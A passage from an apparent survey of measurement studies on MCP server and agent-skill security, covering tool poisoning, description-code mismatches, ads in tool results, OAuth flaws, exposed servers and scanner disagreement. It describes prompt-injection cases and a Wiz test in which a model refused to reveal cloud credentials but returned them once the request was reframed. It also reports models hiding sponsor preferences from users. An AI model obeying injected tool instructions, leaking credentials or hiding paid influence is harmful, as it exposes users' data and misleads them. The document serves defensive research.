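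Kraishan found no poisoned descriptions in 14,353 servers from the official registry and calculated an upper limit of 0.027% on the poisoning rate. That limit is probably too low, because the poisoning detector reads tool definitions, and Kraishan's program recovered definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it downloaded. Using 4,238 as the denominator raises the limit to about 0.09%. Kraishan also had no poisoning alerts to check by hand, so the study doesn't measure how well the detector recognizes a real attack. The detector would also miss disguised instructions.

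| Study | What it counted | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 4 servers with an mcp-scan alert | 73 servers with ten or more stars | 5.5% |
| Li and Gao | 18 servers with suspicious wording | 31,058 servers in four registries | 0.06% |
| Kraishan | No servers with poisoning patterns | 14,353 servers in the official registry | 0% |

Obvious poisoning like that in published demonstrations therefore seems to affect fewer than one in 1,000 servers with public code. The rate could differ for closed-source remote servers, whose descriptions are visible only to someone who connects to them.

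Attackers can also leave a tool's description clean and put their instructions in its results, so a scan of descriptions wouldn't find the attack. In one of Li and Gao's tests, a tool was designed to fail and return an error message about a missing input. The model then tried to supply the "missing" information, which could include private data.

### Honest instructions that trigger alerts

Poisoned tool descriptions are hard to detect because legitimate ones also contain instructions. For example, a database tool's description might include the instruction "call this function first" because the model needs the table names before it can write a query. Li and Gao's poisoned addition tool has an instruction of the same form, to read the user's private key before using the tool. A program that matches phrases can't detect that only the first instruction helps with the user's task.

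One description that Li and Gao flagged is for an email server's `list_emails` tool. It contains an `<Important>` label followed by an instruction to use another tool, `mark_email_as_handled`, to remove the email from the inbox. The developer probably wanted the agent to keep the inbox tidy, but the instruction still carries some risk because a user who only asked to see their email may not want any of it removed. If a second server has a tool with the same name, a host such as Cursor might also run the wrong one.

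Kraishan had to exempt defensive wording, such as telling the model never to treat certain text as an instruction, because these warnings can look like poisoning. A detector that matches phrases loosely will flag many harmless tools, but stricter matching will miss an attacker who rewords the instruction.

### When a description doesn't match the code

A description can mislead a model without containing any instructions, if it is wrong about what the tool does. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, a different team from the Shi and colleagues who studied how developers fix flaws, define the problem for a tool *T* as:

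DCI(*T*) := (claimed function ≠ actual function) or (actual effects not contained in claimed effects)

A tool's function is the job it does, and its effects are what it does to its surroundings, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. The claimed function has to match the actual one exactly, but the effects only have to be disclosed. A tool is therefore inconsistent if it writes a log file without mentioning it, but not if it mentions a log file and never writes one.

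The paper divides these mismatches into seven subtypes and illustrates each with a tool that searches for files:

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the file |
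| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
| Undeclared resource use | "Search local files by name" | First builds an index of the whole disk |
| Undeclared lasting change | "Search local files by name" | First gives every user of the computer full access to the folder |
| Undeclared data leak | "Search local files by name" | Also uploads the search terms to a remote server |

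The first four concern the tool's function, and the last three concern its effects. They aren't equally dangerous. An agent that relies on the overclaiming tool might miss a file, while one that relies on the misclaiming tool would destroy it.

### Checking 19,200 tools

Shi and colleagues built a program, DCIChecker, to find these mismatches. For each tool, it extracts the description and the function that runs when an agent calls the tool. It follows that function's calls to other parts of the project, up to three levels deep, and records sensitive operations such as network requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, then compares the description with the collected code.

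The comparison depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. In a test on 400 real tools, the model found only 47% of the mismatches when prompted to check whether the description and code were consistent. When prompted to check whether they were inconsistent, it found every mismatch, but about a fifth of its alerts were false. DCIChecker therefore uses both prompts. If the answers differ, even if only about the subtype, a third prompt has the model weigh the two explanations and decide. The third prompt was needed for 38% of the tools in the test.

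The 400 tools were randomly selected, 200 from those DCIChecker had flagged and 200 from those it had passed. Human reviewers found 8 errors among the flagged tools and 5 among the passed ones. The paper reports that 96% of alerts were correct and that DCIChecker found 97% of mismatches.

The 97% figure is too high for the share of mismatches the program found across the whole ecosystem, because flagged tools made up half of the test but only 11% of the tools it checked. If the program missed mismatches in 2.5% of the roughly 15,100 tools it passed, as it did in the test, it missed about 380 and found about 83% of the total. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five errors.

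Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers in the marketplace crawl by Guo and colleagues. It flagged 1,907 of them, or 9.93%. Another 2,170 had no description to check, possibly because the Python software kit can take a tool's description from a code comment and some developers left the comment out. Excluding these tools raises the rate to 11.2%, and correcting for DCIChecker's errors would raise it further, to about 13%.

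In total, 775 servers (35%) had at least one inconsistent tool. This is much higher than the share of inconsistent tools, because the average server had almost nine tools. Just 183 servers, each with at least three inconsistent tools, accounted for 60% of the mismatches.

Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of mismatches. About three-quarters of mismatches concerned a tool's function. The remaining quarter, about 470 tools or 2.5% of all tools studied, had undeclared effects. Undeclared effects are more relevant to security, although a tool with a misdescribed function can also do damage.

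### Mistake or deception?

Shi and colleagues don't estimate how many of the mismatches are deliberate. They suggest that many overclaiming descriptions list features the developer hoped to add. An attacker would usually have more reason to hide a function than to invent one, though an exaggerated description could draw calls away from a better tool.

Mismatches on the same server also tend to be alike. On servers with more than one mismatch, about two-thirds belonged to the server's most common subtype. Shi and colleagues think this may come from a developer's habits or reused templates, which would suggest carelessness.

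It can be hard to tell whether an individual mismatch is malicious. One tool is described as providing weather forecasts, but its code looks up exchange rates, which seems to be a copying mistake. Another is supposed to just repeat a message, but it also returns a secret key from the server's settings. A thief would more likely send the key to their own server, so this could be leftover test code or a teaching example.

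In a third case, a tool for a cryptocurrency exchange is described as requiring the user's approval for each order, but its code submits orders without that approval. The developer may have expected the host to handle confirmation. If so, the description would be accurate unless the agent was in auto-run mode.

A misleading tool description can cause harm even if the developer didn't intend to deceive anyone. One tool is described as converting PDF files on the user's own computer, but it uploads them to an outside service. The developer may have just worded the description badly, but a user who converts a confidential contract with the tool still discloses it to a third party.

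The mismatch rate therefore doesn't measure how common tool poisoning is. It can include badly described tools that contain no instructions for the model, and it can miss poisoned tools that do exactly what their descriptions promise but carry an extra instruction. To show that a mismatch is deceptive, researchers would need other evidence, such as data going to the tool's author or code written to avoid detection.

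### Advertisements in tool results

Operators of agent tools may also want to influence what an agent recommends or buys. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) defines an ad as a paid item in a tool's results, either a sponsored product or an affiliate link, which earns the operator a commission if it leads to a sale.

In November 2026, researchers collected the addresses of 332,130 remote MCP endpoints from the documentation of ad networks, the code of published packages, public logs of web certificates, 41 MCP directories, and configuration files that users had posted on GitHub. They tried to connect to every address without logging in, and 101,363 (30.5%) answered and listed what they offered.

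To see ads in results, the researchers had to call the tools. They chose tools that appeared to only read information, had a language model write queries suited to them, and got usable results from 79,892 servers. They also read the code of 122,656 packages for local servers without running it.

Searches for signs of advertising flagged 30,509 remote servers, but many of these signs had innocent explanations, such as a company promoting its own product or offering a tool for managing ad campaigns. Language models reviewed a sample of the servers, and Pouryousef and colleagues counted an ad only if two reviews agreed.

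The researchers confirmed advertising on 579 servers, or 0.57% of the open endpoints. Of these, 495 had sponsored or affiliate content in their metadata and 226 returned ads when the researchers called their tools, with 142 in both groups. The 226 servers that returned ads are 0.22% of open endpoints, but the researchers estimate from their sample that about 0.56% of the servers they could have reviewed do so.

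Only 52 of the packages (0.04%) served ads. This may be an undercount, because a package can fetch ads from its developer's server without any sign of them in its code. The figures for remote endpoints are also minimums, because the researchers couldn't see results from another 159,724 endpoints that required credentials, and they sent only a few queries to each tool they did call.

### Who places the ads, and what the agent can see

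The researchers identified 173 ad networks that target AI agents, but only 10 servers referred to one in their metadata. On about half of the 226 servers that returned ads, the operators had inserted the ads themselves. The operators' true share is uncertain because the source of 42% of the ads is unknown and operators are the easiest source to identify.

Most of the operators' ads were affiliate links. These don't necessarily change what an agent recommends, because an operator can add a commission code to a product that would have appeared anyway. Sponsored items can change which results the agent receives and their order, but the researchers found operators inserting them on only nine servers.

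Few of the ads were easy to recognize. The researchers looked for five kinds of disclosure in 6,499 ads, following American and European rules on advertising:

| Disclosure | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| Names the advertiser | 30.0% |
| States the commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| Has an explicit sponsored label | 9.3% |
| Is separate from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| Explains why the ad was selected | 5.5% |
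| None of the five | 42.2% |

About 65% of the links also hid their destination, mostly behind a redirect on the operator's own site. An agent would have to open such a link to find out where it led. Ordinary ad blockers wouldn't help much, because EasyList, a widely used blocklist, matched only 4.5% of the links.

To test whether servers match ads to the query, the researchers sent repeated and varied queries to 171 tools. They measured the overlap between two sets of ads on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Repeating a query gave an average overlap of 0.94. Changing the topic reduced the overlap by 0.42, and keeping the topic but asking where to buy something reduced it by 0.40. Changing the topic had no effect on the ads from 45% of the tools, while 29% of the tools replaced nearly all their ads.

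Even a good ad label may not reach the user. A web page shows the user an ad beside its label, but in MCP both are text in the model's context, and the model can recommend the product without mentioning that someone paid for it. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that servers mark each ad in a separate field, which the host could show to the user regardless of what the model writes. Honest operators might adopt this, but operators who now hide their commissions could leave the field blank.

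Most earlier research on advertising to agents used ads written by researchers. According to Pouryousef and colleagues, those experiments showed that sponsored tags, promotional wording and position in a list can change what agents choose, and that models told to favor a sponsor can hide this from users. This census instead looked for commercial influence in tools that agents can already use. It recorded the results an agent would receive, but not what the agent then recommended or how many people used these servers, so it doesn't measure the effect of that influence.

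### Changes after approval

A user approving a tool sees, at most, its description at that time. Li and Gao found that hosts fetch new descriptions when they restart, and at other times, and pass them to the model without checking them.

Kraishan used the official registry's history to study changes to 8,900 servers with more than one published version. The listed description, packages or remote addresses had changed for 51% of these servers, and 41% had at least one change that Kraishan calls silent, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the wording or destination changed.

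The 41% figure is less alarming than it sounds because any edit to a server's description counts as a silent change, even a corrected typo, and 36% of the servers had edited theirs. These descriptions are also the registry's descriptions of whole servers, not the tool descriptions that the model reads. Many of the edits were probably corrections to new listings, since the median time to the first change was less than a day among servers that changed.

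A smaller group of 370 servers (4.2%) kept their names but moved a remote address to a different hostname. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine moves, but the registry cannot distinguish a move from a takeover. The change would reach users whose hosts look up the server in the registry, while users whose configuration files contain the old address would keep connecting to it.

Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity alert from Kraishan's scanner. Kraishan suggests this is because less careful developers both revise their listings more and make more security mistakes. The association doesn't show that the changes made the servers less safe.

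A crawl that reads each tool description once can't detect changes. If a server adds a malicious instruction a week after its release, a crawl on the first day will record a harmless tool. A crawl on the eighth day may find the instruction, but it won't show that users had approved a different description.

Few studies have followed the same servers over time. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* tracked one registry for 89 days. Padilla scanned live servers repeatedly, but about 42% of them disappeared between scans roughly three days apart. To learn how often tools change after approval, researchers would need to request the full tool list from the same servers at regular intervals and compare the definitions. They would also need to record when users approved each tool, or at least when each definition first appeared.

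According to the OffSecML Wiki, users can detect changes in their tools with mcp-scan's tool pinning feature, which uses hashes. A hash can't show whether a change is harmful, so someone still has to read the new description, and there may be nobody to do that when an agent runs unattended.

Pinning a description also doesn't reveal changes to the code behind it. SecurityBrief reports that the company Island found 32 servers whose code appeared to download content from the internet and run it. Island couldn't tell from its scan what they would run. Whoever controls that content could change what a server does without publishing a new version or editing its description.

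## Probing live servers: authentication, exposure and turnover

Researchers have to contact a remote server to learn whether it requires a login or is still running. Their estimates of the share of servers without authentication range from 23% to 92%, mostly because they define missing authentication differently and because login requirements keep some servers out of their samples.

### Finding live servers

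Many remote servers appear in no registry, so researchers look for them with internet search engines such as Shodan and FOFA. These engines contact huge numbers of addresses and store the replies, which researchers can search for text typical of MCP, such as `mcp-session-id` or `tools/list`. The security company Knostic compiled more than 100 search filters of this kind.

Researchers also find servers through public certificate logs. A site needs a certificate to offer encrypted connections, and the logs list the names on new certificates, so `mcp.example.com` can appear there even if nobody has advertised it. They also search package registries for names containing "mcp" and check each package's metadata for the address of a hosted version. Padilla combined eleven sources, including all of these.

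Most of the addresses found this way don't lead to a working MCP server. To check an address, a program sends `initialize`, the first request of the protocol's old handshake, and tests whether the reply follows the protocol. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 28,715 candidates from FOFA and Shodan and confirmed 7,973 as live servers. Two researchers checked 100 of the confirmed servers by hand and found one mistake.

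A program that sends only this request may miss servers built solely for the July 2026 version, so later studies will need an additional test. Model Context Protocol describes a new optional request, `server/discover`, that could serve as that test.

### What researchers may call

A server's list of tools shows what it offers, but researchers have to call a tool to find out whether a stranger can use it. Calling an unknown tool might delete a record or send an email, so each team set limits. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes a scan that read each server's list of tools but called none of them. Zhou and colleagues tested logins with their own accounts and stopped before any step that would have compromised a real user.

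In the advertising census, Pouryousef and colleagues treated a tool as read-only if the server marked it that way or, when there was no marking, if its name contained a verb for reading. They also left out tools whose names suggested private data. These and other rules excluded 61% of the 1.18 million tools the researchers found. The rules can fail because the server's developer writes both the markings and the names.

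Padilla went further by sending test attacks and looking for indirect signs that they had worked. In one case, an altered search made a document server return far more data than usual, which showed that an outsider could manipulate its database query. Padilla didn't try to overload any server and didn't read or keep the returned documents.

These limits leave the most dangerous tools the least tested. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, by the security company Wiz, describes servers with tools for deleting customer records and changing access rights. Wiz didn't call those tools, so it couldn't confirm that they all worked.

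### Counting exposed servers

Censys, which runs an internet search engine, found 12,520 exposed MCP services on April 28, 2026, four days after it began looking for them. By May 6 it had found more than 21,000. Much of that increase probably came from the scan reaching more of the internet.

Earlier scans found far fewer servers. Goldberg, in *Exposing the Unseen*, counted 1,862 exposed servers and checked 119 by hand, all of which listed their tools to anyone who connected. In December, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the security company Bitsight had found roughly 1,000 servers with no authorization. The scans' methods differ too much to calculate a growth rate from these counts.

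Censys sorted the services by the names of their tools. It found 1,056 that offered direct access to databases and 687 that offered control of a computer system, for example by running commands. About 90 had a tool with a name like `run_command` or `execute_command`. These names don't prove that the tools work, and some of the servers were fakes. One called `prod-corp-mcp-server` seemed to expose a company's API keys, but Censys thinks it was probably a honeypot, a decoy meant to attract attackers.

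About 43% of the services had exactly the same set of tool names as at least one other service. These included 319 regional versions of a "Civic Agent Network".

Censys's count doesn't measure what share of servers lack a login. A server that properly requires OAuth doesn't reveal its tools to a scanner, so Censys doesn't count it.

### Four in ten without a login

Zhou and colleagues did include servers that required logins, so their data can give a share:

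| Access | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A static token or API key works like a fixed password that the user copies into the host's settings. It is simple, but it offers no standard way for the user to log in and approve access to an account.

The advertising census supports the 40.55% figure. Its 30.5% share of open endpoints rises to about 39% if we exclude endpoints that neither answered nor requested credentials.

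### How an OAuth login can go wrong

OAuth lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. For example, when an agent needs to read a user's notes on an online service, the host opens the service's login page in a browser, and the user logs in and approves the request. The service then sends the browser to a return address with a one-time code attached. The host collects the code and exchanges it for an access token, which it includes in later requests. If the code goes to the wrong address, someone else may be able to get the token.

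The service therefore needs the host's name and return address in advance. On the ordinary web, a developer usually registers these once by hand. That is impractical for MCP, where any host might connect to any server, so many servers offer dynamic client registration. The host submits its own details, and the server accepts them automatically.

An attacker can use the same process to register an address they control, then send the victim a link to the genuine login page. If the victim logs in and approves the request, the code goes to the attacker. Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in a server that gives coding agents access to a company's error reports.

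They tested 119 OAuth servers for nine types of flaw and found at least one in every server. The four most common were:

| Flaw | Servers | Share of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can register any return address | 114 | 95.8% |
| A login works without PKCE or with a weak form of it | 81 | 68.1% |
| The approval page doesn't show the return address | 72 | 60.5% |
| The server doesn't strictly check the return address during login | 28 | 23.5% |

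PKCE ties each authorization code to a secret that the host creates for that login, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret. It doesn't prevent the registration attack, because an attacker who writes the login link can use their own secret.

The researchers checked every flaw by hand and report 325 in total, although their counts for the nine types add up to 335. Vendors were still acknowledging and fixing the flaws, but nine had already received CVE numbers, seven of them for open registration.

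Some flaws arise because one login depends on another. On 81 of the servers, users also had to authorize access to a separate service, such as a note-taking app. Seven servers stored the final return address in a part of the link that an attacker could edit, and didn't check it afterward. On one of them, which managed databases, an attacker could take over a victim's account by changing the address.

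Flawed OAuth is also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study, OAuch, in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attackers could bypass PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. The samples aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that finding at least one flaw in nearly every MCP server is less unusual than it sounds.

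The most common flaw may become rarer because the July 2026 revision of MCP deprecated dynamic client registration. In the replacement method, the host publishes its details at a web address it controls. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* gives summer 2027 as the earliest removal date for the old method, and servers can keep it for older hosts until then.

### How 2,428 OAuth servers became 119

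The 119 servers make up only 4.9% of the OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues found. The researchers needed dynamic registration to automate their tests, and they then removed servers they couldn't test safely or completely:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth servers found | | 2,428 |
| Didn't advertise dynamic registration | 1,310 | 1,118 |
| Duplicates of other servers | 387 | 731 |
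| Turned out to require no login | 32 | 699 |
| Restricted by company access controls | 316 | 383 |
| Failed to connect or run | 207 | 176 |
| Advertised registration that didn't exist | 50 | 126 |
| Completed the login without any user action | 7 | 119 |

This selection strongly affects the claim that every server had a flaw. The most common flaw was in dynamic registration, the feature a server needed to be included in the test, so the 1,310 servers that didn't advertise it probably don't have that flaw. The 316 servers behind company access controls may also be more secure than the ones any researcher could log in to.

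Selection doesn't explain the whole result, however, because at least 102 of the 119 servers (86%) had a problem with PKCE or the approval page, and neither problem depends on how the host registered. The result is good evidence about public servers with automatic registration, but it doesn't show how many of the other 2,309 OAuth servers have flaws.

Duplicates made up 35% of the 1,118 servers with dynamic registration, which suggests that the 7,973 live servers in the larger survey also include many copies. These copies could have raised or lowered the 40.55% figure.

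### Attacking live servers

Padilla confirmed 640 servers in four runs between July 15 and July 24, 2026, and tested 414 of them with a program called Corvus. The others rejected its requests, gave replies it couldn't use, or went offline before testing. After manual review, Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to developers, 19 of which were public when the paper appeared.

Corvus itself raised many more alerts, flagging command injection on 38 servers, server-side request forgery on 29, and tool poisoning on 47. Padilla warns that these counts are estimates because nobody has yet measured Corvus's accuracy against a labeled set of servers, so the 47 alerts don't show that 11% of the 414 live servers have poisoned tools. Dividing the 68 vulnerabilities by 414 wouldn't give the share of vulnerable servers either, since one server can have several.

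Some of the confirmed findings rest on indirect evidence. Padilla asked a document server called epwforge to fetch a page from the internal address where Amazon's cloud keeps temporary credentials. The response took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, which Padilla took as evidence that the server could reach the address. But requests to that address normally take a fraction of a second, so the delay could also mean the request timed out.

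Wiz provides stronger evidence that such attacks can work, because its researchers obtained temporary cloud credentials from a small number of servers. One server Wiz tested passed requests to a language model with access to the server's command line. The model refused a direct request for the credentials but returned them when the researchers described the task as checking the server's access role.

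Padilla also reports 687 tools that offered command-line access without authentication. Censys reports the same number of system-control services, although Padilla counted tools on 640 servers and Censys counted services among 12,520. The match may be a coincidence, but Padilla's figure needs an independent check. It is also based on tool names and descriptions, so it doesn't show how many of the tools would run a stranger's command.

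### Why the authentication figures differ

Padilla found that 91.8% of the audited servers didn't use OAuth and in places describes them as "unauthenticated". That is a mistake, because some of them required a static token or an API key. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues combines servers with no authentication and servers with tokens or keys, which comes to about 70%:

| Measure | Study | Servers | Rate |
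|---|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | Padilla | 380 of 414 audited | 91.8% |
| No OAuth | Zhou and colleagues | 5,545 of 7,973 live | 69.55% |
| No authentication | Zhou and colleagues | 3,233 of 7,973 live | 40.55% |
| No credentials needed to call a tool | Padilla, July 21 run | 106 of 464 confirmed | 22.8% |

Sampling probably explains most of the remaining gap between 70% and 91.8%. Padilla confirmed a server only if it completed the handshake without credentials, so the audit excluded any server, including those using OAuth, that answered the first request with an authentication error. If four-fifths of the OAuth servers in Zhou and colleagues' data had been excluded this way, about 92% of the remaining servers would lack OAuth.

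The researchers also looked in different places. Padilla's sources included Hugging Face and other platforms where developers often post experiments, while Zhou and colleagues relied on two internet search engines. Authentication is unlikely to have become that much rarer in the few months between their audits.

The 22.8% figure is lower than 40.55% partly because it comes from a stricter test. A server can list its tools to anyone but require a key to use them. Among the exposed servers Wiz examined, about 70% listed all their tools to an anonymous caller, but only about 42% returned real data when called. Zhou and colleagues appear to have classified servers mainly by their handshake responses, so some of the 3,233 servers they counted as open might also refuse tool calls.

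However, Padilla's two figures are hard to reconcile. The paper states that all the tested servers were open to anyone, yet the largest run found only 106 servers that allowed tool calls without credentials, far fewer than the 414 in the audit.

The best available estimate is therefore that about 40% of live servers require no login. The share whose tools a stranger could use is probably lower.

### Gone in three days

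Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 (41.6%) didn't answer as MCP servers on July 24. Padilla attributes this mainly to short-lived deployments, such as previews of unfinished software and servers running on developers' laptops.

The 41.6% is better read as the share of servers that were unreachable than as the share that had closed for good. The second scan found only 25 servers that hadn't been in the first. If servers were shutting down at that rate, we would expect many more new ones to replace them, unless the ecosystem was collapsing. A network fault or a difference between the scans could explain part of the drop. Some servers may also have been paused, as free hosting platforms often do with programs that nobody is using. A third scan a week later would have shown how many came back.

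Of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical, 9 (22%) were missing on July 24, compared with 44% of the others. The critical group is small, but the difference makes sense if people keep the more powerful servers running because they use them.

Turnover makes flaws harder to fix. A researcher who reports a vulnerability may find the server gone before anyone replies. The same code can reappear at a new address, so a server's disappearance does not show that the flaw was fixed.

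### Test servers and customer records

An open server is only a problem if it offers something strangers shouldn't have. For example, a company may deliberately let anyone search its public documentation. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data.

One open server gave access to a company's customer database. Its operator had meant it for internal use but didn't require a login, so anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The paper doesn't say how many servers it selected, so we can't calculate how common such cases are. If 1% of the 3,233 open servers held similar data, about 32 databases would be exposed.

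Wiz found a higher rate of serious exposure in its data on companies' cloud systems, where about 10% of the exposed servers gave access to a sensitive system. One returned a named person's retirement-account balance without a login, and another exposed an internal list of security problems that also contained passwords or keys. Wiz sells cloud security and doesn't report how many servers it tested. Its sample also likely contains fewer hobby projects than an internet-wide scan, so the 10% figure shouldn't be applied to all open servers, but it suggests that exposure is more serious among servers that companies run.

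Wiz links the problem to old software. Nearly all the exposed servers it found used the protocol's original 2024 version, which had no authentication. But Censys found that 89% of the services it found used the March 2025 version. The scanners may have caused this difference, because an MCP server normally agrees to the version a client requests if it supports that version.

Attackers can use the same search methods as researchers. The SANS Internet Storm Center reports that scanners from several sources repeatedly requested a list of AI models from one machine, although it hosted none. If attackers find an open MCP server, its operator may not notice. The server often connects to the company's database with its own stored password, so an attacker's request looks like any other when it reaches the database and causes no failed login.

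## Why scanners disagree about the same tools

Many of the most alarming figures about agent tools are counts of scanner alerts. Holzbauer and colleagues cite one study that found security vulnerabilities in 26.1% of 31,132 skills and another that found critical flaws in 13.4% of 3,984. They also report that ClawHub's scanners marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing scanners rate 96.89% of MCP servers as risky.

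These labels cover very different problems. The study behind the 13.4% figure also found milder problems, such as API keys left in the code, in 36.8% of skills. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026, not the Guo team that crawled MCP marketplaces) reports that the security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills. These appear to be the same skills that produced the 13.4% figure, which would mean that collection had fewer than two confirmed payloads per 100 skills.

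*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes ClawHub's "suspicious" label as advice to review a skill before trusting it, so the label doesn't mean malicious either. The paper reports that by May 31, 2026, the registry's automated review had rated 37.8% of skills suspicious and 0.3% malicious.

### What each scanner checks

Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation, whose registry they studied, and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. They compared the results of three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills:

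| Scanner | What it checks | What it tends to miss | Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using about 70 antivirus engines and lists of harmful web addresses | Harmful instructions and excessive access | 7.7% |
| Static analysis | Patterns in code and text, such as dangerous commands and exposed passwords | Whether the user would expect the action | 6.6% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Instructions and declared capabilities, partly with a language model | Malware in bundled files and behavior at runtime | 48.7% |

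SkillSpector flags so many skills because it reports risky access even when that access is disclosed. One skill, `scald/granola`, copies a user's meeting notes to local files through the user's existing login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, while the registry gave it a "clean" verdict. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct, since the score describes what the user is agreeing to.

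The registry's "malicious" verdict can also apply to a skill that harms people other than its user. One example is `pkiv/browse`, a browser automation skill that openly promotes getting past CAPTCHAs and bot detection. It may do exactly what the person who installed it wanted, while harming the websites it visits.

### Few tools get a second alert

The three scanners flagged 35,600 skills between them, but 82% of those were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged just 468. Koc and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. No pair scored above 0.082.

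Holzbauer and colleagues found similar disagreement when they compared the marketplaces' own scanners with two others, Cisco's Skill Scanner and an analysis that they built with OpenAI's GPT-5.3:

| Scanner | ClawHub skills flagged | Skills.sh skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's scanner | 41.93% | |
| GPT-5.3 analysis | 38.8% | 27.28% |
| VirusTotal | 36.20% | |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 16.74% | 14.04% |
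| Agent Trust Hub | | 13.76% |
| Snyk | | 7.69% |
| Socket | | 3.79% |

All five Skills.sh scanners examined the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but only one scanner flagged 6,032 of those, and all five flagged just 33. The GPT-5.3 analysis flagged a third of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, which is barely more than chance, since it flagged 27% of Skills.sh skills overall.

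Results also change over time. When Holzbauer and colleagues collected VirusTotal's reports in early 2026, it had flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned. By the end of May, that share was about 8%. The number of flagged skills rose only from 4,421 to 5,225 while the registry roughly quadrupled. Newer skills may have been safer, or VirusTotal or ClawHub may have changed how they classify results.

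Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they specialize, not because they are deficient. Of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict from the registry's review, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. But the review takes the scanners' results as input, so its verdicts aren't an independent test of the scanners. Koc and colleagues also count a missing scan as no alert, so SkillSpector may have no result for some of the skills it appears to have missed.

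Low overlap could equally mean that most alerts are wrong. Xiong and Zhang tried to tell these explanations apart by comparing ClawHub's scanners with human judgments. Two reviewers labeled 180 skills without seeing the scanner results, then discussed their disagreements. The skills came from a pool of 276 whose files exactly matched an archived copy, so the results may not represent the whole registry.

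| Scanner | Alerts that reviewers agreed with | Concerning skills flagged | Other skills left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 67% | 61% | 81% |
| Static analysis | 75% | 22% | 95% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% | 85% |

Both explanations seem partly right. Between a quarter and a half of each scanner's alerts were wrong, and each scanner missed many concerning skills. Reviewers also found an estimated 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged concerning. But they were judging whether a skill had a definite problem that deserved human review, which is a much easier standard to meet than malice.

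### How 97% of servers can be "risky"

Chen and colleagues built MCPZoo, the collection of 64,611 distinct MCP servers that Schipper discusses. AI agents set up each server, diagnosed failures and tried repairs. More than 37,288 of the servers (about 58%) responded to real protocol requests.

The 96.89% figure comes from running existing scanners on this collection. The researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were correct. They also found clear inconsistencies between scanners.

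This doesn't mean that about half of the servers are risky, because one server can have many alerts. If a server had four alerts, each with an independent 50% chance of being correct, there would be a 94% chance that at least one was. A correct alert may also describe a minor weakness that nobody could exploit.

The 96.89% figure probably includes every server with an alert from any scanner. If so, the rate rises with each scanner added. Ten scanners that each flagged a random 30% of servers would together flag 97%.

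Grouping tools together has the same effect. Holzbauer and colleagues report that at least one scanner flagged 19% of skills on Skills.sh, but 46% of repositories contained a flagged skill. Among repositories with skills that users had installed more than 1,000 times, the share was 61%. Large repositories have more chances to contain a flagged skill.

A scanner that grades severity can make the same ecosystem look much safer than one that counts every server with a finding, because a simple count gives a minor code pattern as much weight as a stolen password. Schipper's scanner places 63% of MCP servers in its lowest risk band. It recorded 45,525 findings on 17,852 of 74,101 servers, and more than half of the findings were a single code pattern of the lowest severity.

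Even an accuracy figure for one scanner depends on how researchers sample its alerts. Kraishan checked 42 alerts of each of seven types and found that just over half were correct. Rare types counted as much as common ones, so the figure may differ from the share of all the scanner's alerts that were correct. Kraishan also counted undecidable cases as false alarms, which lowers the figure.

### Checking alerts against the rest of the project

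Most scanners examine a skill by itself. Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many flagged skills would look harmless if examined alongside the rest of their repositories. For example, a skill that deploys software to a company's servers is less surprising in the repository of a deployment tool.

The study started with skills that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 analysis had rated as high risk. Because the same skill can appear in several repositories, the study counted skill-repository pairs and found 8,153. It then removed skills from ClawHub, which have no GitHub repository to examine, and skills stored at the top level of a repository. It drew a random sample of 3,000 pairs from the rest and copied the repositories for 2,887 of them.

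For each combination, a language model read up to 200 lines from the skill's instructions and the project's README, plus up to 100 lines from each of three other files. It assessed whether the skill fit the project and whether the repository looked malicious. A separate score measured the project's maturity from its age, size, activity and popularity. The overall score combined the two, with 70% of the weight on the model's assessments.

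About 72% of the skills matched their project's subject at least moderately, and only 15 combinations (0.52%) remained suspicious at the end.

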